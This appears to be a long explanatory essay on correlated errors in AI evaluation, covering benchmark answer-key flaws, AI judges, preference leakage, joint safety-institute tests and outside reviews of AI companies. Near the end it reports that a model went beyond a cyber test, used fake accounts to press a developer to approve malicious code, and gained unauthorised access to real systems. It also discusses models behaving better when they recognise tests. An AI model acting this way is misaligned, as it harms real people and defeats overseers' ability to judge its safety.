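Some benchmarks test the evaluators themselves. RewardBench 2 tests reward models, which score a model's answers to guide its training, and can also test ordinary AI judges. For most questions, the evaluator has to pick the one good response out of four. *Beyond Rubrics* (June 2026) still used 1,263 of the benchmark's 1,865 cases to compare judges.

Two AI judges labeled the 475 factuality questions in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4o first sorted the responses, some of which it had written, into accurate and inaccurate ones. Claude Sonnet 3.7 then picked the most accurate response in each set of four. The researchers discarded the questions on which the two judges disagreed, about 30%, and spot-checked the rest.

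Discarding questions on which two judges disagree removes the mistakes that only one judge makes and keeps those that both make. The number of mistakes left depends on how correlated the judges' errors are, which can't be determined from the agreement rate alone. Suppose each judge picks the best of four responses. If they err independently and agree on 70% of questions, each is right about 83% of the time, and only about 1% of the surviving labels are wrong. But they would also agree on 70% if each were right 75% of the time, both were wrong on 12.5% of questions, and they chose the same wrong response on 60% of those. About 11% of the surviving labels would then be wrong.

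A judge that shares those mistakes gets credit for them, while one that avoids them loses points. The test is therefore partly circular for models related to GPT-4o and Claude, but not completely, since Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored only 73.3% on the factuality questions it had helped to select. That low score may also reflect unstable verdicts or a different prompt.

Factuality counts for a sixth of the final RewardBench 2 score, and the rest of the benchmark depends less on model judgments. People checked every mathematics and safety item, and programs checked whether responses followed precise instructions.

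Older benchmarks for reward models also share material. The first RewardBench, which supplied one of Kohli's four tasks, took many of its answer pairs from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, according to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), though people checked the labels. RM-Bench, ReWordBench and M-RewardBench later reused RewardBench's prompts. Malik and colleagues built their benchmark largely from unpublished prompts from real users, partly to avoid such reuse.

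### Judges that favour their own students

Developers often train a model on text written by a stronger one. If the stronger model or a relative of it later acts as judge, it may reward habits the trained model learned from that text. Li and colleagues call this preference leakage. It differs from a judge's preference for models that make mistakes similar to its own, because Li and colleagues controlled the source of the resemblance.

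Three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each answered 30,000 prompts, and each set of replies was used to train a separate copy of a student model. The students started from versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so other teachers had not already influenced their replies. The three teachers then judged the students against each other on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

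For each student, the researchers compared its win rate under its own teacher with the average of its win rates under both teachers:

excess = (own teacher's win rate − average win rate) / average win rate.

The preference leakage score is the mean excess of the two students. If GPT-4o's student wins 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges, its average win rate is 50%. Its excess is 20%, because 60% is one-fifth higher than 50%.

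| Teachers and judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

If two students are equally good, a score of 23.6% means that each judge picks its own student in about 62% of comparisons, enough to make that student look better.

The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 do not show that these judges are fair. The score measures only how far two judges differ, so a shared bias cancels out. If both favored GPT-4o's style equally, GPT-4o's student would win too often under both judges and the score would still be zero.

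The leakage weakened with distance. The next results are for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| How the judge is related to the model that wrote the training text | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's text | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The score also depended on how the students learned. It was only 5.2% when they learned from the teachers' choices between pairs of responses instead of imitating the teachers' text.

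Much of the effect came from the style and formatting of the responses. In a rerun with a newer Gemini judge, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the responses to remove their characteristic style. Removing their formatting instead lowered it to 9.8%. Asking a judge whether it recognises the author is a poor safeguard, because the judges could not reliably recognise their own students' writing, even though a small classifier identified the teacher 82% of the time.

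There is little evidence from real leaderboards. Li and colleagues treat three Vicuna models as students of GPT-4. These models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 is the judge, than in users' votes. With only three models, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

People wrote HLE's reference answers, but contributors used models to filter the questions. They tried each question on several leading models, and it went forward only if the models failed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through.

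This filter makes a test harder but also increases the proportion of questions with wrong reference answers, because a good model will nearly always fail them. If each attempt was a separate question, 4% of them had wrong reference answers, and no model ever matched a wrong one, all the faulty questions would pass the filter and make up about 22% of the 13,000. The experts who reviewed those 13,000 then had to find the faulty ones. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full.

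That article reports that an audit by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, found about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers wrong or misleading. HLE's organisers later put the error rate at 18%. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang et al., 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions, accepting 668 unchanged, revising 1,143 and marking 689 as uncertain. Many revisions concerned the worked solution or the notation rather than the answer. Eight models gained an average of 7 to 10 points on the revised test, and 30 to 40 points on questions where the problem or its answer had been faulty.

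Physicists in Ansari and colleagues' audit reviewed 98 text-only physics questions from HLE that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. They attributed 86 of the failures to the question or reference answer, four to the grader and eight to the model. The full set had 202 questions, so at least 43% were flawed in some way.

GPT-5.6 Sol's score on these physics questions rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the auditors removed the 86 flawed questions instead of repairing them. The model's accepted answers went from about 96 out of 202 to about 91 out of 116, so the gain came from having fewer questions. The auditors also examined only GPT-5.6 Sol's failures, so flawed questions on which only its rivals lost points stayed in. This favours GPT-5.6 Sol in the corrected comparison.

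HLE's original filter also biases comparisons between models. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, point out that a test made of questions certain models failed will make those models look worse than equally able newer models. Closely related models should also be at a disadvantage, since they tend to fail the same questions. In HLE's paper, GPT-4o scores 2.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro, released after the test, scores 21.6%. Part of that gap is real progress, but the scores alone don't show how much.

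### How SWE-bench's successor inherited its faults

SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems from open-source projects. A model solves a problem if its fix passes the tests that the project's programmers wrote for their own fix. Three experts independently reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024. AI developers used it widely to measure progress.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported a second review, covering 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 82 problems, which is at least 16% of the full set. The most common flaw was a test that required details missing from the problem description. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, so a working fix that used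 any other name failed.

The review also found that all the leading models it tested could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks, so they must have seen those tasks in training. A model that remembers the original repair can pass a faulty test that a sound solution would fail, so faulty tests and leaked answers together reward memory over skill. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

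SWE-Bench Pro had harder tasks, but its builders also took them from the histories of software projects. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Overly strict tests were again among the main faults. Programmers write a project's tests to check particular changes, so any benchmark that collects such tests automatically is likely to have this problem. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit in which 15% to 24% of the tasks were judged unsolvable.

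The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound tasks could account for at most 70 points of that score, so at least ten points must have come from broken ones. Some tests accepted incomplete repairs. Some models also copied solutions from the projects' histories, which had already led the testing firm Artificial Analysis to drop the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

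### When the model is right and the key is wrong

Errors in answer keys matter more as models improve. If 10% of a test's reference answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 90%. A model that correctly answers 95% of the questions with correct reference answers, and gives the key's wrong answer on half of the rest, scores 90.5% and ranks above the perfect model.

TheoPhysEval, from October 2026, shows that a model can be more accurate than the answer key used to grade it. Specialists contributed 50 unpublished research calculations, most of which a world expert could finish in about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49, including several that Chandra and colleagues had at first marked wrong. When consulted, the specialists who had set those problems found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answer was right in every case.

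Corrections of this kind miss any mistake the model shares with the key if only a disagreement prompts a second look. Some of the specialists had also used AI tools to help solve their problems, so the answers Astra matched were not always a person's unaided work. Another specialist could test both concerns by solving from scratch a random sample of the problems on which Astra and the key agreed.

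### Publishing only the best result

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena, which has no answer key, let a small group of companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In the study's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points.

On the usual scale for such ratings, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. The gain comes from taking the highest score among several versions, whereas a company that can test only one version gets the mean score on average. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a 100-point gain corresponds to a standard deviation of about 65 points among the versions' scores.

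Choosing the best of ten versions is ordinary product development if the versions really differ in quality, and the winner may deserve its high score. The practice is misleading when the differences in score are due to luck. The researchers therefore also ran experiments on the real Arena, and found that submitting several versions could give an advantage even when the underlying models were identical. Fresh votes on the chosen version would help separate luck from quality, since only the part of its advantage due to quality should persist.

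Survation also left readers with a filtered record in 2015, when it withheld a poll because the result stood out. A company in the Arena instead withholds results that don't stand out enough. This differs from herding because it makes the published scores too high, rather than too similar.

### How many things a set of benchmarks measures

Benchmarks that share graders and material should give similar scores, but similar scores alone don't establish shared error. Malik and colleagues compared the scores of 17 reward models on RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and the two halves of the PPE benchmark. The correlations between these five sets of scores ranged from 0.89 to 0.98.

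Principal component analysis condenses such a table by finding the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the next best combination, and so on. Here the first component accounts for about 96% of the variation, as if the five sets measured nearly the same thing.

The choice of models explains much of that figure. The researchers deliberately trained three of the 17 on reversed preferences, and one of these scored just 6% on RewardBench 2. Any sensible benchmark will rank such models last, which pushes every correlation towards 1. Among the other 14, the published scores give correlations from 0.26 to 0.91, and the first component's share drops to about 74%. RewardBench and RewardBench 2 are the most alike, while RewardBench is least like the half of PPE that records human preferences. These estimates are rough because there are only 14 models,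 but the five sets clearly measure more than one thing.

Even a very high correlation between two benchmarks' scores does not prove that their errors are correlated, because good models should do well on every sound test. Suppose models' true ability has a standard deviation of ten points and each benchmark adds an independent error with a standard deviation of three. The correlation between the scores is then 100 / (100 + 9), or 0.92. If the benchmarks shared half of their error variance, it would rise only to 0.96. Correlations between scores mostly reflect differences in ability, so they cannot be used in the effective-number formula, which requires correlations between errors.

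Agreement with a different kind of evaluator is better evidence of real ability. Li and colleagues report that Arena-Hard's ranking of models had a rank correlation of 0.967 with the ranking from human users' votes. Those users may still share some of an AI judge's preferences, such as one for well-formatted replies.

Measuring shared error requires an outcome from outside the benchmarks, just as measuring polling error requires an election result. Malik and colleagues had such an outcome because they also used their reward models to train another model. A reward model built on Llama 8B Instruct beat one built on Tulu 8B on all five sets of scores, with 72.6% against 55.5% on RewardBench 2. But the trained model scored lower with the Llama-based reward model (54.5) than with the Tulu-based one (60.7). The researchers concluded that a reward model used for training should come from the same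 lineage as the model it trains, but none of the five sets of scores measures whether the lineages match.

The Llama-based model was better at a different task, picking the best of 16 finished answers, by 56.4 to 51.5. All five sets of scores therefore favored the better model for only one of the two uses.

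## Evaluation organisations: joint government tests and outside reviews of AI companies

Organisations that evaluate AI can share tools and evidence, as benchmarks do. Governments have set up AI safety institutes that test models together, and some AI companies let outside evaluators review their claims about risk. A second opinion adds less than it seems to if two institutes get the same result from the same AI judge, or if a reviewer agrees with a company after reading only the company's own report.

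### Three joint tests

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the first joint test as a "proof-of-concept". Two larger exercises followed in 2025.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Two, reported as Model A and Model B |
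| Tasks | Three benchmarks | Safety prompts, cybersecurity | Agents: data leaks, fraud, cybersecurity |
| Languages | 14 in one benchmark | Ten | Several, including Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili |

In the pilot, the US institute tested Llama on exam questions in 14 languages. The model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

For the second exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. The cybersecurity part added over 130,000 prompts and 40 longer tasks, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*. An AI judge scored the replies to the safety prompts, and human annotators checked the scores. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the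 judge disagreed with the annotators more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages. The rate was highest in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%).

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, also mentions large gaps in Japanese and Telugu. It cites the same exercise, so it does not add a second measurement.

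The third exercise tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. AI judges disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of verdicts, depending on the judge model. If each verdict is pass or fail, 41% is not much better than a coin toss, which would disagree with people half the time. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili in most risk categories. UK AISI, the British institute, says AI judges can give a rough indication but cannot yet reliably replace people for this work. The two models tested as agents passed about 57% and 35% of the tests in their best languages. Pass rates reached 99% in the earlier exercise, but it used conversations and different models.

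A disagreement rate does not show whether the judge's scores are too high or too low. Suppose people would pass 40% of an agent's runs, and the AI judge passes all of those plus a quarter of the rest. The judge gives the agent a score of 55% and disagrees with people on 15% of runs, which is the bottom of the reported range. If four institutes each scored 400 runs with this judge, their results would typically be about 2.5 points from 55%. That agreement would seem to confirm the score, even though it is 15 points too high. If the judge wrongly passed as many runs as it wrongly failed, its score could be right at the same disagreement rate.

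### Who designed, ran and scored the tests

Adan and colleagues studied how much control each participant had over the joint tests. Their PAAI framework (power, access, adequacy and independence) divides power into two parts. Design authority means deciding what to test and how to score it, and infrastructure authority means controlling the computers, data, funding and access to models. The researchers also distinguish contributing content from setting the rules, because an institute can write new tasks without having any say over how they are scored.

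Adan and colleagues coded 29 records, one for each institute in each exercise it could have joined. Singapore and the UK had recorded roles in all three exercises, and the other eight institutes had roles in two. The table, based on their totals, shows the number of exercises in which each institute did each kind of work.

| Institute | Led or designed new parts | Ran models | Led |
|---|---|---|---|
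| Singapore, UK (each) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| US, Japan (each) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| France | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| South Korea | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kenya | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every exercise, the lead institutes also ran the models and built the analysis tools. In the multilingual part of the second exercise, Singapore ran the tests for all ten languages on its own platform, Moonshot. It also wrote the guide for human annotators, built the software that calculated the scores and led the analysis. Annotators in different countries worked from the same definitions, so an unclear definition could have caused them all to make the same mistake. The human verdicts are the best available check on the AI judge, but they aren't independent of the lead institute's choices.

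Kenya's role grew between the second and third exercises. In the second, its staff annotated and analysed replies in Kiswahili. In the third, they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring guide. Of the four institutes that designed new parts without leading, only Kenya had no record of running models. Canada, a much richer country, did not run models in either exercise, so national income alone does not explain which countries ran them.

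Some institutes ran their own checks. Japan and Australia ran separate tests in the second exercise. In the third, France tried a different prompt for the judge, and South Korea varied the size of the models and the randomness of their answers. These checks can reveal when a result depends on one setting, but they are less likely to reveal a fault in the shared tasks. In Kohli's experiment, a new prompt barely changed how often AI judges erred together.

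Adan and colleagues point out that the judges in the third exercise did worst in the languages of participants with the least control. India had no institute in the network to represent Telugu and Hindi. The second exercise fits this pattern less well. Its largest disagreement was in Japanese, even though Japan was one of the leads and its staff did the Japanese annotation. The researchers say they cannot show from their records that the division of control caused the judges' failures.

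The records also don't show everything the institutes did. The pilot's report names only its three leads, and later reports may describe the leads' work more fully than other members'. "None recorded" therefore means that no published document mentions a role. The documents don't show whether Canada and Kenya chose not to run models or lacked the opportunity, or whether Kenya could have repeated the tests alone.

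Adan and colleagues' own coding is a small example of a panel that talks before it reports. Three researchers coded each case separately, then discussed their differences until they agreed. They did not publish how often they had agreed before the discussion, so readers can't tell how clear-cut the codes were.

### Why institutes want common tools

One aim of the network's second exercise was to work "towards a common approach to evaluation methodologies" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025). Common tools make results comparable. For example, results in Kiswahili differed by up to 31 percentage points between Mistral Large and Gemma 2. If two institutes had each tested one of these models with their own prompts, nobody could have told how much of that gap came from the prompts.

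Suppose a set of tools typically shifts scores by three points, in an unknown direction, and each test adds a separate error of one point. If the same tools score two models, the shift cancels out and the measured gap between them is typically off by 1.4 points (√(1 + 1)), compared with 4.5 points (√(10 + 10)) if a different set of tools scores each model.

Two institutes can score a single model more accurately if they use different tools. When they average their results, the typical error is 3.1 points with the same tools and 2.2 with unrelated ones. Shared tools therefore make it easier to tell which of two models is safer, but harder to tell how safe either one is.

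The shift cancels only if it is the same for both models, and judges tend to favour models similar to themselves. Cancellation helps even less with comparisons between languages. In the second exercise, the judge's ratings differed from people's on 18.9% of Japanese replies but on no more than 5% in four other languages, so an apparent difference in safety between two languages could come from a difference in the judge's accuracy.

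### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outside reviewers of AI companies have a different problem, because most of their evidence comes from the company they are reviewing. Anthropic publishes reports on whether its models could cause a catastrophe, including through misalignment, where a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. In August 2026 the company raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

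According to its table of contents, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm that misalignment could cause. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but Claude is not an independent evaluator of itself.

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave much less credit to alignment training and safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that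 the methods used would detect a higher risk.

Reaching the same conclusion for a different reason can make it more secure, but here it mostly shows that "low" can cover very different levels of risk. Suppose a catastrophe requires that a model is more capable than people believe, that it is misaligned and that the safeguards fail. If each has a 1% chance and they are independent, the risk is one in a million. A reviewer who trusts only the limit on capability would put the risk at up to one in a hundred. Both risks might be called low. The reviewer's reason will also stop applying sooner, because models keep getting more capable.

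METR's view of those capabilities also rested partly on evidence from outside its own tests. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, one of the main models in the risk report, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model did so well that the tests could not set an upper limit on its capabilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, drawing partly on past trends and a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic.

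For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues used only Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, so they could not catch a misleading test result unless something in the report pointed to it. The internal version did include examples missing from the public one, and these led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

When reviewers depend on the company's evidence, their agreement can add little. Suppose there is an 80% chance, before any review, that the risk is low. Suppose also that the reviewers would agree with the company that the risk is low 95% of the time if it is low and 80% of the time if it is higher. Their agreement raises the chance that the risk is low to only 83%. If better evidence reduced that 80% agreement rate to 30%, their agreement would raise the chance to 93%.

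Under the same assumptions, disagreement from the reviewers who depend on the company would lower the chance from 80% to 50%. Their criticism is stronger evidence than their agreement, because a company's own report normally leads readers towards the company's conclusion.

METR has disagreed with Anthropic more than once. METR (2026) found in May that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from models that automate research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These disagreements make it less likely that METR simply defers to Anthropic, but they don't show that METR would notice a danger missing from the company's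 evidence.

### Errors that reach every evaluator

Two organisations can agree on what a model did without knowing why it did it. The UK institute gave Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

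The institute and the company published separate analyses in October. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved them or because they recognised that they were being tested. If models behave well because they recognise tests, every organisation that uses recognisable tests will overestimate their safety, even if the organisations work independently. More tests of the same kind would increase agreement without correcting this error.

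Evaluators can also inherit a fault from a supplier. In four other incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), one outside partner built all the tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected them to the real internet. Because the four incidents share a supplier, they are weaker evidence about how often such tests go wrong in general than four incidents with different suppliers would be.

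Anthropic found the fourth incident partly because staff were collecting transcripts to share with METR. While doing so, they came across some tests with internet access that an AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents of similar or worse severity. An outside review can therefore expose a gap before the reviewers have formed an opinion, because someone has to gather the evidence first.

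### Who can redact or delay a report

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received company equipment, workspace and use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions in their reports, but it cannot veto them, as Boero notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). The company's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

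*Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each covering a set scope of work. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Arrangement | What evaluators can see | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto or redact the review |
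| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's access | Require limited redactions, but not veto |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Material within an agreed scope | Redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic had power over the October review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that the company made no redactions and that its feedback changed none of their conclusions.

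The next assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. METR was free to disclose this, and published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic did not redact METR's highest-level conclusions about risk. But METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers who can't see it can't check whether they would interpret it as METR did.

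Australia's polling inquiry faced a similar difficulty in 2020, when it had to judge polls without their raw data. METR has seen the data it is judging, but anyone who wants to check its reading must do so without that data, as the inquiry did. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that safety standards can't develop if they rely on opaque judgement, because the field has no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, also said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

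METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Like the government institutes, METR can compare companies by the same standard. But if its methods miss a certain kind of misbehaviour at one company, they will probably miss it at the others too, and favourable findings about all four would then share the same error.

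Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to hold it to account, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. According to Gyges, an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside.

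Anthropic's definition of independence covers money and operations. For example, evaluators should not own shares in the company. The definition does not cover friendships or a shared workplace, which could make reviewers reluctant to criticise or mean that both sides start from the same assumptions. Like the pollsters' motive to herd, these ties make influence plausible but do not prove it, and METR's public criticism of Anthropic is some evidence against such influence.

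### The AEF-1 standard

In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for independent outside evaluations. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators need at least the freedom to ask a model their own questions, and ideally access to its internal workings. They also need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time to be thorough, and control over what they test, how they test it and how they present the results. The standard also covers openness about methods.

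In its June test of Mythos 5, METR could query the model but said it would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic to make a more confident assessment. Its October review of the risk report relied only on the company's document. That review may be a useful check on the report's argument, but it didn't independently test a model.

Adan and colleagues checked eight evaluations involving African evaluators against AEF-1, and none documented all of its conditions for the African participants. They add that few academic evaluations anywhere would. They also warn that organisations with good access and equipment wrote most of the existing standards, and may have assumed resources that others lack.

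AEF-1's conditions concern an evaluator's independence from the company it evaluates, not from other evaluators. Five organisations could each meet the standard and still use the same AI judge, tasks and outside supplier. Each would be free to publish its findings, but their errors could be as closely correlated as those of five AI judges. The standard makes a company less likely to distort an evaluation, but the correlation between evaluators' errors has to be measured separately.

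### Testing evaluation organisations for herding

Adan and colleagues' records and METR's reviews don't test whether evaluation organisations herd. The before-and-after test for pollsters checks whether a firm's results are closer to earlier polls than to later ones. Applying it to evaluators would require several organisations to measure the same property of the same version of a model, report it on the same numerical scale and date each result. Joint exercises don't provide this because they combine the institutes' work in one report. Risk reviews don't either, since they often give a verdict in words, and the reviewer reads the company's verdict before writing one.

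The test would also need many results. Suppose that for each result from one organisation, three others publish equally precise estimates beforehand and three more do so afterwards. If the organisation always moves its result halfway towards the earlier average, a test at the usual 5% level would need about 70 of its results to have an 80% chance of detecting this. Even then, the test would exclude any results the organisation decided not to publish.

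Successive drafts are a smaller but more practical source of evidence. In March 2026, METR (2026) published separate reviews of two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, with an appendix on how the reviews differed. Readers can compare the versions and their reviews to see whether the company moved towards its reviewer's position or the reviewer towards the company's. A reviewer might move because of new evidence or pressure to agree, so readers would also need a record of what evidence arrived between the two drafts.

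## Ways to make evaluators' errors differ

A panel gains far more from adding an evaluator that makes different mistakes than from adding another like those it already has. Nine judges whose errors have a mean correlation of 0.39, as Kohli's did on MNLI, are worth 2.18 independent votes. A tenth judge with the same correlation to the others would raise that to 2.21, while an equally accurate judge whose errors were unrelated to the rest would raise it to 3.18.

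The larger gain assumes that the judges give unbiased numerical scores and that the new judge gets about 31% of the total weight. With equal weights, the new judge adds only 0.44 of a vote. It adds even less in a yes-or-no majority vote, where it can only turn a 5–4 split into a tie. The new judge can be fairly inaccurate, though. If its errors have twice the variance of the others', it still adds half a vote, and they would need about 30 times the variance before it added as little as a tenth similar judge.

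Evaluators with unrelated errors are hard to find. The least correlated pair in Kohli's panel of nine judges had an error correlation of 0.16. A tenth judge with that correlation to all nine would add about 0.45 effective votes under ideal weighting. None of the existing judges added nearly that much. When Kohli removed each one in turn, the number of effective votes fell by at most 0.13, and for two judges it rose slightly.

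### Programs written separately that fail together

Software engineers faced correlated errors decades ago with N-version programming. In this method, several teams write a program to the same specification, the programs run at the same time, and a vote settles any disagreement. The vote corrects one team's mistake only if most of the other teams avoided it.

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They told the students not to discuss the work. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran each program on a million more tests and counted a failure whenever any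 of its 241 outputs differed from those of a trusted reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 127 expected if failures were independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults affected more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task required. Every common fault that Knight and Leveson had analysed involved programs from both universities. The figure of 127 was calculated as if every test were equally hard, so shared difficulty may explain much of the excess, as the researchers suggested.

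Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry test. On 429 of a million inputs, at least two of those 48 programs failed together, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent.

Voting still reduced failures, from 387 inputs for the average program to 131 for the average majority of three programs. The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, probably because of a geometry mistake that the researchers found in many of them. The mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. These shared failures account for about 157 of the average program's 387 failures and practically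 all of the 131 that remained after voting. Voting therefore removed nearly all the failures that the programs did not share, but only about a sixth of the shared ones.

Changing the model seems to help more than changing the programming language or the prompt. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of that possible gain.

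### Imposing different methods

A model from the 1980s explains why keeping programmers apart is not enough. Let d be the chance that a program written by a certain method fails on a given input. If two people write programs separately by that method, the chance that both fail on a random input is

average of d² = (average of d)² + variance of d.

If the programs failed independently, the probability that they fail together would be the first term alone. The variance is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, so they fail together more often than that.

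Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written by deliberately different methods, A and B. The chance that both fail is then

average of d<sub>A</sub>d<sub>B</sub> = (average of d<sub>A</sub>)(average of d<sub>B</sub>) + covariance of d<sub>A</sub> and d<sub>B</sub>.

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

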